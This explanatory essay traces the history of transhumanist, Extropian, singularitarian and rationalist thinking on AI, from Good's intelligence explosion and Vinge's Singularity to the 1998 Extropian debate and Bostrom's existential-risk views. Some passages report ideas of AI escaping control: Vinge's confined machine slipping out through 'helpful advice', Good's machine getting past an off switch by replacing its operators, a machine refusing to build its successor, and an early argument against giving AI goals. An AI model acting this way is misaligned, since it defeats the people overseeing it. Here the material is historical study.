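# Transhumanists, technoprogressives, singularitarians and rationalists: how they differ and what they share on AI

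## The ideas these communities share

Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Technoprogressives, the left wing of that movement and its allies, want democratic governments to regulate such technologies and ensure everyone gets a fair share of them. Singularitarians, in the strict sense, work to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. The term is also used loosely for people who expect such intelligence to arrive and cause a break in history. The rationalists discussed here are the community around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, not the philosophical school of Descartes. They set out to reason better and came to spend much of their effort on AI.

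Readers interested in AI meet these groups early, partly because much of the subject's vocabulary spread through their mailing lists, websites and institutes. The Extropians, the mainly libertarian transhumanists around the Extropy Institute, started one of these lists in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote as lukeprog (2012), credits it with hundreds of discussions whose ideas the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Muehlhauser was running one of the institutes at the time, and the list's early years are private, so outsiders can check only part of his claim. Readers also meet these groups through their ties to Silicon Valley. *Transhumanism*, by the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), connects powerful people at Google, PayPal and SpaceX with transhumanism and finds that the influence has run in both directions.

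### The technologies

Human enhancement, the least radical of the shared ideas, means using drugs, genetic changes or devices to improve healthy people's abilities. Pills for concentration already do this in a small way. Advocates of radical life extension want to slow or reverse ageing itself instead of treating the diseases of old age one by one.

Cryonics is meant for people who will die before medicine can save them. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, made the case for it in *The Prospect of Immortality*, which he first self-published in 1962. He argued that medicine keeps improving and that chemical activity nearly stops in liquid nitrogen, so a body frozen today could be kept until doctors can repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death. Two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and ice crystals turned out to do massive damage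 to cells. Alcor, founded in 1972, later adopted vitrification, which reduces the structural damage, but nobody has yet revived a patient.

The hope of repair rests largely on molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything, from diamonds to healthy tissue, by putting molecules in place one at a time. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that non-biological assemblers cannot work, and most of today's nanotechnology industry does something else. Uploading is even more speculative. Someone would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run that network as a program on a powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memory and character would continue as software. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have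 survived.

Farman traces the premise behind uploading to cybernetics, the post-war science of feedback, which treated a thermostat, an animal and a mind as systems that take in information and adjust to it. If a mind is fundamentally a pattern of information, it can move from one material to another, and a machine can have one too. This leads to the idea of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. A superintelligence could in principle invent all the other technologies described in this section, so people who expected one soon had reason to worry about AI instead of problems such as which antifreeze to use in cryonics.

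### Transhumanism before 1988

Hopes of this kind are a century old. In *Daedalus* (1923), the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that people would use genetics to make themselves taller, healthier and cleverer, and would gestate children in artificial wombs. J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) discussed space colonies, bionic implants and disembodied brains. The biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, supplied the name "transhumanism" in 1957. His essay would surprise many who use the word now because, as Farman notes, it contains no technological forecasts and asks for techniques of spiritual development. Farman also describes both Huxley and Haldane as eugenicists, which critics of transhumanism still bring up. Ettinger used "transhuman" in a 1972 book without mentioning Huxley. The writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030,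 then gave the idea a following. He taught futures studies in New York and Los Angeles, published the manifesto *UpWingers* in 1973, and gathered a circle of Californian futurists. Clubs for life extension, cryonics and space colonies multiplied in these years, but they had little contact with one another and no common creed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them, at some stage, to take control. Later writers quote the version by the British statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better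 machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good answered two objections. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be bad value, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. The second objection was that a machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that it could still improve itself bit by bit. He also estimated,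 half jokingly, what the machine would be worth. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100 billion to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million Keyneses, or one "megakeynes". He added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

The weak step is from "better" to "explosion". A machine can beat any single person and still be no match for the thousands of engineers whose combined work produced it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down even as the designers get cleverer. Good had partly answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he supposed that the main difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton's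 only a small percentage on top of that. He had no data for this guess about costs. He also guessed that it would all happen in 1978. By 1965 he would say only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. That forecast failed as well, though the argument does not depend on when the loop starts.

Later writers have examined which human jobs AI must take over to complete the loop. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three cases. AI might accelerate progress by improving software alone, by improving software and chip technology, or by improving both and expanding chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first.

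### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, renamed Good's argument and made it more pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

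Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and he based his dates on its steady progress. He then followed I. J. Good's argument that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up and includes the creation of still greater intelligence at still shorter intervals. Vinge compared this with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a second jump of that size would put the future beyond any current model. He called this the "Singularity", a word that the mathematician John von Neumann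 had already used in conversation for the point past which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against thinking machines, and if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he thought, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computing power kept growing, but that does not answer the philosophical objections. Anyone who proposes to regulate or stop AI has to answer Vinge's argument that the Singularity, if it is possible, would come even if every government opposed it. He reasoned that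 each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

Vernor Vinge also thought that confining the machine would fail. He compared it to a person locked in a house who can send only limited data to jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and over a period of years, as the prisoner experienced them, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to secure an escape. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough for safety would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

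Vinge preferred intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds through networks and interfaces. He thought it would be much easier than AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human being. He proposed practical projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, portable access to networks, software for group work, and nerve-to-silicon links for artificial limbs. He did not want to cut AI research to pay for them. He had hoped to show that amplification was also safer than AI, but admitted that he could not. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than human minds, which were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. Still, the best outcome he could imagine was one in which humans became their own successors.

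### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 people were using "Singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He had co-founded MIRI under the name Singularity Institute.

Accelerating change is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the future will bring more change than the recent past would lead us to expect. Its stronger claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can forecast with fair precision when AI will arrive.

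Vinge's event horizon school holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind. Its strong version says the future will be absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being as clever as it is. This goes too far. Animals don't understand human thought, yet many predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them well enough to survive.

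The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence. In the strong version of the claim, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. If *k* is 0.9, the sum is 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets physical limits or until *k* falls because the easy improvements have run out. The weak step in Good's argument therefore depends on the value of *k*, which nobody had measured in 1965 or 2007.

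The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example was a forecast for the year 2099. Suppose that machines pass human intelligence in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity according to LessWrong, and that computing power doubles every two years. On the theory of accelerating change, the doubling continues at the same pace, so after 54 years and 27 doublings, computers in 2099 will be about 134 million times as powerful as in 2045. A believer in the event horizon will refuse to give any figure, because minds beyond our understanding will have been making the decisions for half a century. A believer in the intelligence explosion will say that this pace is far too slow after 2045, because it was set by human engineers, and the engineers will now be machines that think at the speed of transistors.

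The choice between them also affects what one should do. Someone who trusts the curve can wait and prepare, while someone who believes in total unpredictability has little to plan for. If the first self-improving machine determines what follows, its design matters a great deal. The Singularity Institute held this last view. It thought AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, which Moore's law would not supply, and that intervening was worthwhile only because the outcome was still open.

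### Takeoff, existential risk and alignment

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. A hard takeoff happens very quickly, while a soft one takes years or decades. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that one local system would improve itself and make a sudden jump. The economist Robin Hanson also expected very fast change eventually, but thought it would be gradual and spread across many parties. The speed of a takeoff is separate from its mechanism, though people often confuse the two. Human engineers might produce a sudden jump without the AI improving itself, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff even though he thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

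An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom wrote a paper on the concept in 2002. When his book *Superintelligence* appeared, the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised his argument for counting AI among these risks. People now largely decide whether other species survive, whatever the animals do, and a superintelligence would have the same power over people. The Singularity Institute dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. Its concern was that an AI indifferent to people might use the scarce resources they need for something else.

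Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky's earlier, narrower term, Friendly AI, meant a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humanity. The idea predates both terms. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an explosion of machine design might lead to Utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reprints, Good explained that an off switch would not be enough because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He asked for an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980, but the organisations that took it up came later.

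| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* magazine |
| 1991 | The Extropians' mailing list opens |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute |
| 1998 | Nick Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two donors found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2004 | Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes found the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the technoprogressives' think tank |
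| 2005 | Bostrom opens the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2006 | Hanson and Yudkowsky begin writing on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2011 | Effective altruists in Oxford set up the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism (e/acc) takes shape on Twitter |

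## The Extropians and their mailing list

Two graduate students in Los Angeles wrote the first common creed for enthusiasts of cryonics, life extension and space colonies. Max More, born Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. According to The Observer (1995), he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, then left for California to write a doctorate on personal identity. There he met Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. In the list thread *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bell recalled coining "extropy" in January 1988 while studying entropy as a measure of information. He wanted a word for a movement towards greater information, and "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning.

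They brought out the first issue of *Extropy* that year. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996. The second carried a letter from John Hospers, the Libertarian Party's first presidential candidate. *Next Steps* (2006), the Extropy Institute's closing letter, dates the Institute's founding to 1990, though some histories give 1992. More later remarked, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that two students with no money are not the best way to start an organisation. Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the list who had founded and funded the Institute. He co-founded his own institute a year later.

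The early Extropians were also a subculture with a sense of humour. *The Subculture*, a book chapter on them, describes a handshake in which two people shot their joined hands towards the sky. Some members came to events dressed as space colonists, and several took new names, as the founders had.

### How the list worked and who was on it

An email sent to the list's address went to all the other subscribers. Replies quoted the message they answered and kept its subject line, which grouped them into a thread. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors in the older public archive, which spans roughly eight years, an average of around 45 messages a day. *Extropians*, a copy of the archive sorted by month, holds 1,633 messages for August 2000, on subjects from anti-ageing medicine to the Darwin Awards. The Extropy Institute promised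 newcomers in its 1997 information sheet that the list "boils over with lively discussion".

Accounts of the mailing list usually name its famous members. These names are often copied from other accounts, and they mix regular posters with people who had a looser connection. Seven of the names can be roughly checked against the surviving records.

| Person | Later known for | Trace in the records |
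|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Overcoming Bias | Posted often in 1998 and ran the list's debate on the Singularity |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | The Singularity Institute and LessWrong | Posted in 1998 and 1999 |
| Hal Finney | Cryptography and early work on Bitcoin | Posted in 1998; wrote two articles for the magazine |
| Wei Dai | "b-money", a design for digital cash | Started threads between 1997 and 2003; hosts an index of the archive |
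| Nick Bostrom | The Future of Humanity Institute | Sent a 1996 email that caused a scandal in 2023; commented on drafts of More's principles |
| Anders Sandberg | Research on human enhancement and brain emulation | Wrote an essay for the Singularity debate, in which other members quoted him |
| Nick Szabo | "Smart contracts" and "bit gold", another design for digital cash | Wrote four articles for the magazine; Hanson invited him to the debate |

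The evidence for Szabo is the weakest, tying him only to the magazine and to Hanson's address book. Any posts he made in the early 1990s would date from the years when the list was private. Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler are also among the names usually given, and they too received invitations from Hanson but wrote nothing for his debate.

### The Extropian Principles

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) sets out the third version of the Extropian creed, which has seven principles. Version 2.6, from 1995, had five: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Members memorised these as "BEST DO IT SO" (Munafo, *Extropianism*).

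Perpetual Progress, formerly Boundless Expansion, calls for more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and the settlement of space. In 1995 More used this section to attack "apocalyptic environmentalism" and to praise market prices for conserving resources. In 1998 he dropped the attack and attributed conservation to "an effective economic system", without specifying what kind.

Self-Transformation is the principle that members should improve their bodies, minds and characters, using tools ranging from meditation to brain-altering chemicals. Max More cut a passage on conquering death through cryonic storage and uploading, and added one on getting along with other people.

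Practical Optimism means expecting a good future and working for it. More contrasted it with waiting in faith for God or the state to provide. The older text had mentioned a Singularity that "some of us" foresaw. More dropped that sentence in 1998, when he also argued publicly against the idea.

Under Intelligent Technology, More treated science as a means to a better life and listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that would bring one. He dropped his earlier claim that technology needs a free market to overcome limits on resources, and added that Extropians do not pursue technical progress for its own sake.

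The largest political change was that Open Society replaced Spontaneous Order. In 1995 More had written that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which markets coordinate independent agents. By 1998 he accepted any society whose members are free to criticise, experiment and leave, even one with hierarchical and bureaucratic institutions. He ruled out theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian states, and said that Extropians did not treat any economic structure as an ultimate end.

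Personal autonomy got its own heading, Self-Direction, under which More rejected coercion even to protect people from themselves. In 1995 he had named "the institutionalized coercion of the State" as the enemy, but the later wording covers anyone who imposes a judgment about safety on others.

Rational Thinking, also a newly separate principle, is the view that no person, book or principle is a final authority and that every belief, including the Extropians' own, must stay open to criticism.

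More had softened the language further than the outlook. The ten books he recommended starting with still included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without a state. Even so, a social democrat could have accepted most of the 1998 text, which would hardly have been possible with the 1995 version.

### Spontaneous order and the burden of proof

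A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many separate decisions without anyone planning it. Languages and market prices both form this way. The idea comes mainly from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom More added to his reading list in 1998. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why. More concluded that prices carry more information than any person or organisation could collect, and he saw similar processes in evolution, ecosystems and the brain.

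This gave Extropians two reasons to distrust regulation. First, a regulator lacks the knowledge scattered among the people it regulates, so its rules will often be wrong. Second, a wrong rule applies to everyone, whereas when people experiment privately, each failure is separate and others can copy the successes. Max More called this kind of experimentation "social parallel processing". Economists usually reply that prices leave out harm to third parties. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, does not pay for the fish it kills unless a court or regulator makes it.

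In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online summit against hindrances to medical research, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey among the speakers. More put the same attitude into a rule, the Proactionary Principle. It opposes the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires the people who propose a new technology to show that it is safe before anyone may use it. More's principle instead requires those who want to restrict the technology to show that serious harm is probable and to account for the benefits that a restriction would prevent. It permits regulation, but only in proportion to the evidence.

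An imaginary pill that slows ageing would save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound. If it has a hidden fault, which only a ten-year trial can reveal, it would kill 20,000 users before anyone noticed. Waiting for the trial would therefore mean 10,000 more deaths if the pill is sound and 20,000 fewer if it is faulty. If *p* is the probability of a fault, waiting is better when 20,000*p* > 10,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third.

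Nobody knows *p* for a new pill, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The precautionary principle requires the maker to show that *p* is low. The maker cannot do this without the trial, so the pill stays off the market for ten years. Under the Proactionary Principle, the pill goes on sale because the regulator has to show that *p* is high and cannot do so either. A believer in spontaneous order would add that doctors, insurers and adventurous patients will start producing evidence at once, and that cautious people can wait for it.

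More had a point about the 10,000. People who die because a drug arrived late do not know it, and officials rarely hear from their families. But his principle works badly when a product's maker knows more about it than the customers do, or when the harm takes decades to appear. It works worst when a mistake is so large that nobody can learn from it. This last case matters a great deal for AI, to which More still applies the principle.

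### What members argued about superhuman AI

By 1998 list members had argued about Vinge's Singularity for years but made little progress, because each meant something different by it. To make the discussion more orderly, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's own version for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list then held an open debate for two weeks in September. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line.

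The movement's founder, More, was one of the sceptics. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not made anyone much cleverer. He also argued that a superintelligence would need money, laboratories and the cooperation of slower minds, and that firms had used computers for decades before the gains showed in their productivity. Sandberg doubted that any small group could use one technology to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because the necessary expertise is spread over too many fields.

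Bostrom objected that if nothing beyond the Singularity were predictable, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good one. He thought that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and would not drop them for nobler ones. He thought its sole purpose might be to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a thing. Yudkowsky, then about nineteen, took nearly the opposite view. He declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He thought that superintelligences would discover what is truly good, and that programmers who imposed goals on an AI would only make it dangerous. He later abandoned this position, and Bostrom's became the starting point for work on alignment.

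Vinge still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer. He feared an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good, and took greater and greater risks in the final hours. He also said the Singularity might fail to happen if the usefulness of software grew only with the logarithm of hardware power. In that case, a second thousandfold increase in hardware power would add no more usefulness than the first.

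The open debate soon turned to speed. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, opened one thread on 7 September by noting that Vinge had retreated from "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable", a claim that was hard to dispute. Hanson then disputed the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. In the collected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he argued that economic growth had accelerated for a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of faster calculating machines had barely changed it. Finney answered that computers were still too weak to make a difference, but that within a few decades they would supply most of the world's thinking power. Hanson replied that even then the total would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

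A thread of 18 September, "The Moore's Law Argument", discussed an essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes them two years of their own time but only one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

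Hanson tested this against history. If the pace depended on humanity's total thinking power, it should have risen with the population, which had tripled since 1930. If it depended on the number of computer researchers, hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, and he did not think anyone expected that. Yudkowsky said he had meant the sum to illustrate positive feedback, not as a forecast, and that he could build such an AI himself, given a Manhattan Project. Damien Sullivan, another regular, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. That loop had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason it should explode.

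Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, given the evidence available in 1998. But all his data came from a world in which people did the research, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when they no longer do.

Hanson was disappointed with his experiment. On 16 September he wrote "O.K. Uncle", having concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than big changes after superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky had never accepted the terms of the debate, complaining in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Hanson was asking about Vinge's concept while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity".

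### Did Bitcoin, rationalism and AI safety come from the list?

More has claimed that "Hal Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin", but the records show only that Finney and Wei Dai were on the list, that Szabo wrote for the magazine, and that all three worked on digital money. The same people also belonged to the circle around the Cypherpunks list, a forum for privacy activists and cryptographers that had digital cash as one of its main subjects. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places Dai on that list from 1994 to 1996, before his first listed thread among the Extropians. Nobody has established beyond dispute who wrote Bitcoin's founding paper of 2008 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and shared membership cannot settle the question.

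The list's link to rationalism is much firmer. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the speed of an intelligence explosion eight years before they shared a blog, where they resumed the argument. Dai's timeline traces one member's path from the Extropians list (until 2003) to Yudkowsky's SL4 list (2002 to 2008) and LessWrong (from 2009). But the list does not account for what the later community taught, much of which came from academic psychology on biases in human judgment.

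The 1998 debate covered takeoff speed, the choice of an AI's values and the danger of a race between states, all of which are still central to AI safety. Good had already raised the problem of control in 1959, and Vinge had already made his case to a NASA symposium. The list exposed these ideas to daily attack. It did not yet have a safety movement, since its most energetic writer on AI was advising programmers not to impose goals on the machine.

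All three claims are also prone to hindsight bias. Historians start from half a dozen famous people and find them on the list, but some 2,000 people posted there and most of them founded nothing. Historians can learn from an archive who wrote what and when, but not whether Hanson and Yudkowsky would have met elsewhere or, for the list's private early years, who had an idea first.

### The closure

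In May 2006 the Institute's board voted unanimously to shut it down. According to the announcement, reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006), the board considered the mission "essentially completed" and planned to turn the website into a library of transhumanism. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) mourned "one of the most intriguing and unique libertarian organizations" and put its declaration of victory in quotation marks. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* noted that the Institute had formally avoided any political philosophy but had attracted many libertarians, and that its final plan was to promote the Proactionary Principle.

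"Victory" overstated what the movement had achieved. Transhumanism had become known well enough for the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to call it the world's most dangerous idea, but nobody had stopped ageing, and by 2006 the movement had a larger organisation with different politics. The mailing list, which had moved to a new platform after technical trouble, continued after its sponsor closed, and members still post there.

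## The World Transhumanist Association and Nick Bostrom

In early 1998, a few months before the Extropians debated the Singularity, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded a second transhumanist organisation, the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom was a young Swede at the London School of Economics, and Pearce was a British utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the happiness and suffering they cause. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) writes that they wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views and a more mature and academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. Bostrom was writing about his own organisation, but the Extropians' handshake and invented surnames make the criticism easy to understand.

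Pearce's own project was to abolish suffering in people and animals, and had little to do with free markets. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he proposed doing this first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering. Different degrees of well-being would then guide behaviour, instead of pleasure and pain.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out the association's principles. Its 22 authors included Max More and Tom Morrow, so the association began with the Extropians' help. Bostrom announced the text in an email on 8 April (*Transhumanist Declaration*, 1998) and asked readers how they explained transhumanism in a sentence. He used to say that people "can and should" use technology to overcome their biological limits, but now preferred to say that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to use rational methods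 to overcome those limits. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom complained that nearly all political thinking treats human nature as fixed while allowing wealth, tools and culture to change. If he was right, people on the left and the right could both be transhumanists without giving up their other politics.

The association started a peer-reviewed journal and an annual conference but remained a loose network until 2001, when Bostrom met with the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker to reorganise it. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution with an elected board. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It also surveyed its members on their politics.

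### The state, equality and risk

The Declaration is short, and the association's detailed views are in the Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom (2003) wrote version 2.1 with help from close to a hundred people and aimed for a broad consensus. The table compares the FAQ with the Extropian Principles and the association's 2009 revision of the Declaration.

| | Extropian Principles (1998) | FAQ 2.1 (2003) | Declaration (2009) |
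|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Law and government are means to happiness and progress; scepticism about coercive political solutions | The state may tax, subsidise enhancement and forbid clearly harmful changes to children | Policy should respect individual rights and follow an "inclusive moral vision" |
| Equality | Not among the seven principles | Public services can pay for enhancements if a society finds its inequalities unacceptable | Solidarity with all people around the globe |
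| Risk | Careful development, without stifling progress | A moral duty to promote the reduction of existential risk | Reduction of existential risk as an urgent, heavily funded priority |

Bostrom starts his discussion of inequality with an argument the Extropians would have liked, that new technologies usually become cheaper. An ordinary citizen today can take antibiotics that no medieval king could buy. But he admits that intelligence amplification might at first be affordable only to the rich, who would then become cleverer and earn still more. He rejects a ban, because technology increases the total a society has to share, and considers progressive taxation and social security coverage for enhancements wiser. He leaves the amount of redistribution to ordinary politics, so a libertarian and a social democrat could both accept the FAQ.

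Bostrom also separates enhancements that benefit everyone from those that only help a person compete. No child gains an advantage if every child grows five centimetres taller. A better immune system for every child benefits them all, because they are healthier and infect one another less. Bostrom wants society to encourage enhancements of this kind. Max More had no such test in the Principles, where individuals decide for themselves how to change.

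The FAQ still took a liberal view of the state. It condemned coercive eugenics and left decisions about reproduction to parents. It said the law should step in only in extreme cases, such as a genetic change that would drastically reduce a child's options in life.

The two organisations were also moving closer together. In October 1998, six months after the Declaration, More announced *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), which dropped Spontaneous Order. He had helped to write the Declaration, so the association's broader politics may have influenced him, though he gave no reason for the change.

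The Declaration changed over time. The French version in *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002) states that transhumanism supports no politician, party or political programme. The 2009 text lacks that statement and includes the call for solidarity, but it still proposes no particular tax or law. It is broad enough for religious believers. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration* describes it as one of the group's two official position documents.

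### What the FAQ advises about superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. A weak one is a human mind running much faster, such as an upload on a fast computer. A strong one is also qualitatively smarter. Speeding up a dog's brain would not give it a human intellect, and there may be thoughts that no human brain could reach at any speed.

Bostrom wrote that the AI systems of 2003 and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence. He expected a serious risk only when AI capabilities approached or passed those of humans. A badly or maliciously designed superintelligence might then be indifferent or hostile to people and cause their extinction. He also worried that an obedient superintelligence serving only its programmers, or the company that ordered it, could permanently deprive most of humanity of its share of the future. He counted this as an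 existential risk even if nobody died.

Bostrom advised making friendliness to humans the machine's top goal. He also wrote that its builders should have to make a strong case, before running the program, that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. This reverses the burden of proof in More's Proactionary Principle. Two years later he went further and wrote that people could regard creating such a machine without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features as a crime against humanity. He did not say who should judge the builders' case. He referred readers to Yudkowsky, who had helped to edit the FAQ, for the method of making a machine friendly.

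### Joy's call to stop, and Bostrom's answer

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that some future uses of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were so dangerous that researchers should relinquish these fields now. The essay drew wide attention, partly because he had been enthusiastic about technology until then.

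Bostrom collected the replies to Joy in the FAQ. The critics said that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and would mean giving up enormous benefits, and that the poorest people might accept more risk in return for better lives. They also argued that a ban could increase the danger by delaying protective uses of the technologies and by weakening those who obeyed it relative to less scrupulous groups who did not.

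These replies are strong against a ban that only some countries obey but weaker against one that inspectors can verify. Bostrom allowed for verifiable bans on military technologies, and noted that better surveillance or a different international system could make more bans enforceable.

Bostrom shared much of Joy's alarm. In a paper on existential risks that he circulated in 2001 and published in 2002, he ranked nanotechnology and superintelligence high among them. In the FAQ he explained why such risks need separate study. People have long experience of floods, car crashes and reactor accidents, and have built institutions to deal with them, but no existential disaster has yet happened. Protection against one also benefits everyone, including those who don't help pay for it, so each person or country has a reason to let others pay. He thought it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of such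 a disaster before humans could become posthuman below 20%, though he admitted that any such estimate is largely subjective.

Bostrom's concept covers lost potential as well as extinction. If humanity's potential includes becoming posthuman, a humanity that survived for a million years without advancing beyond its present state would have lost most of that potential. The ban Joy proposed could therefore be an existential disaster itself if it held forever.

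### Differential technological development

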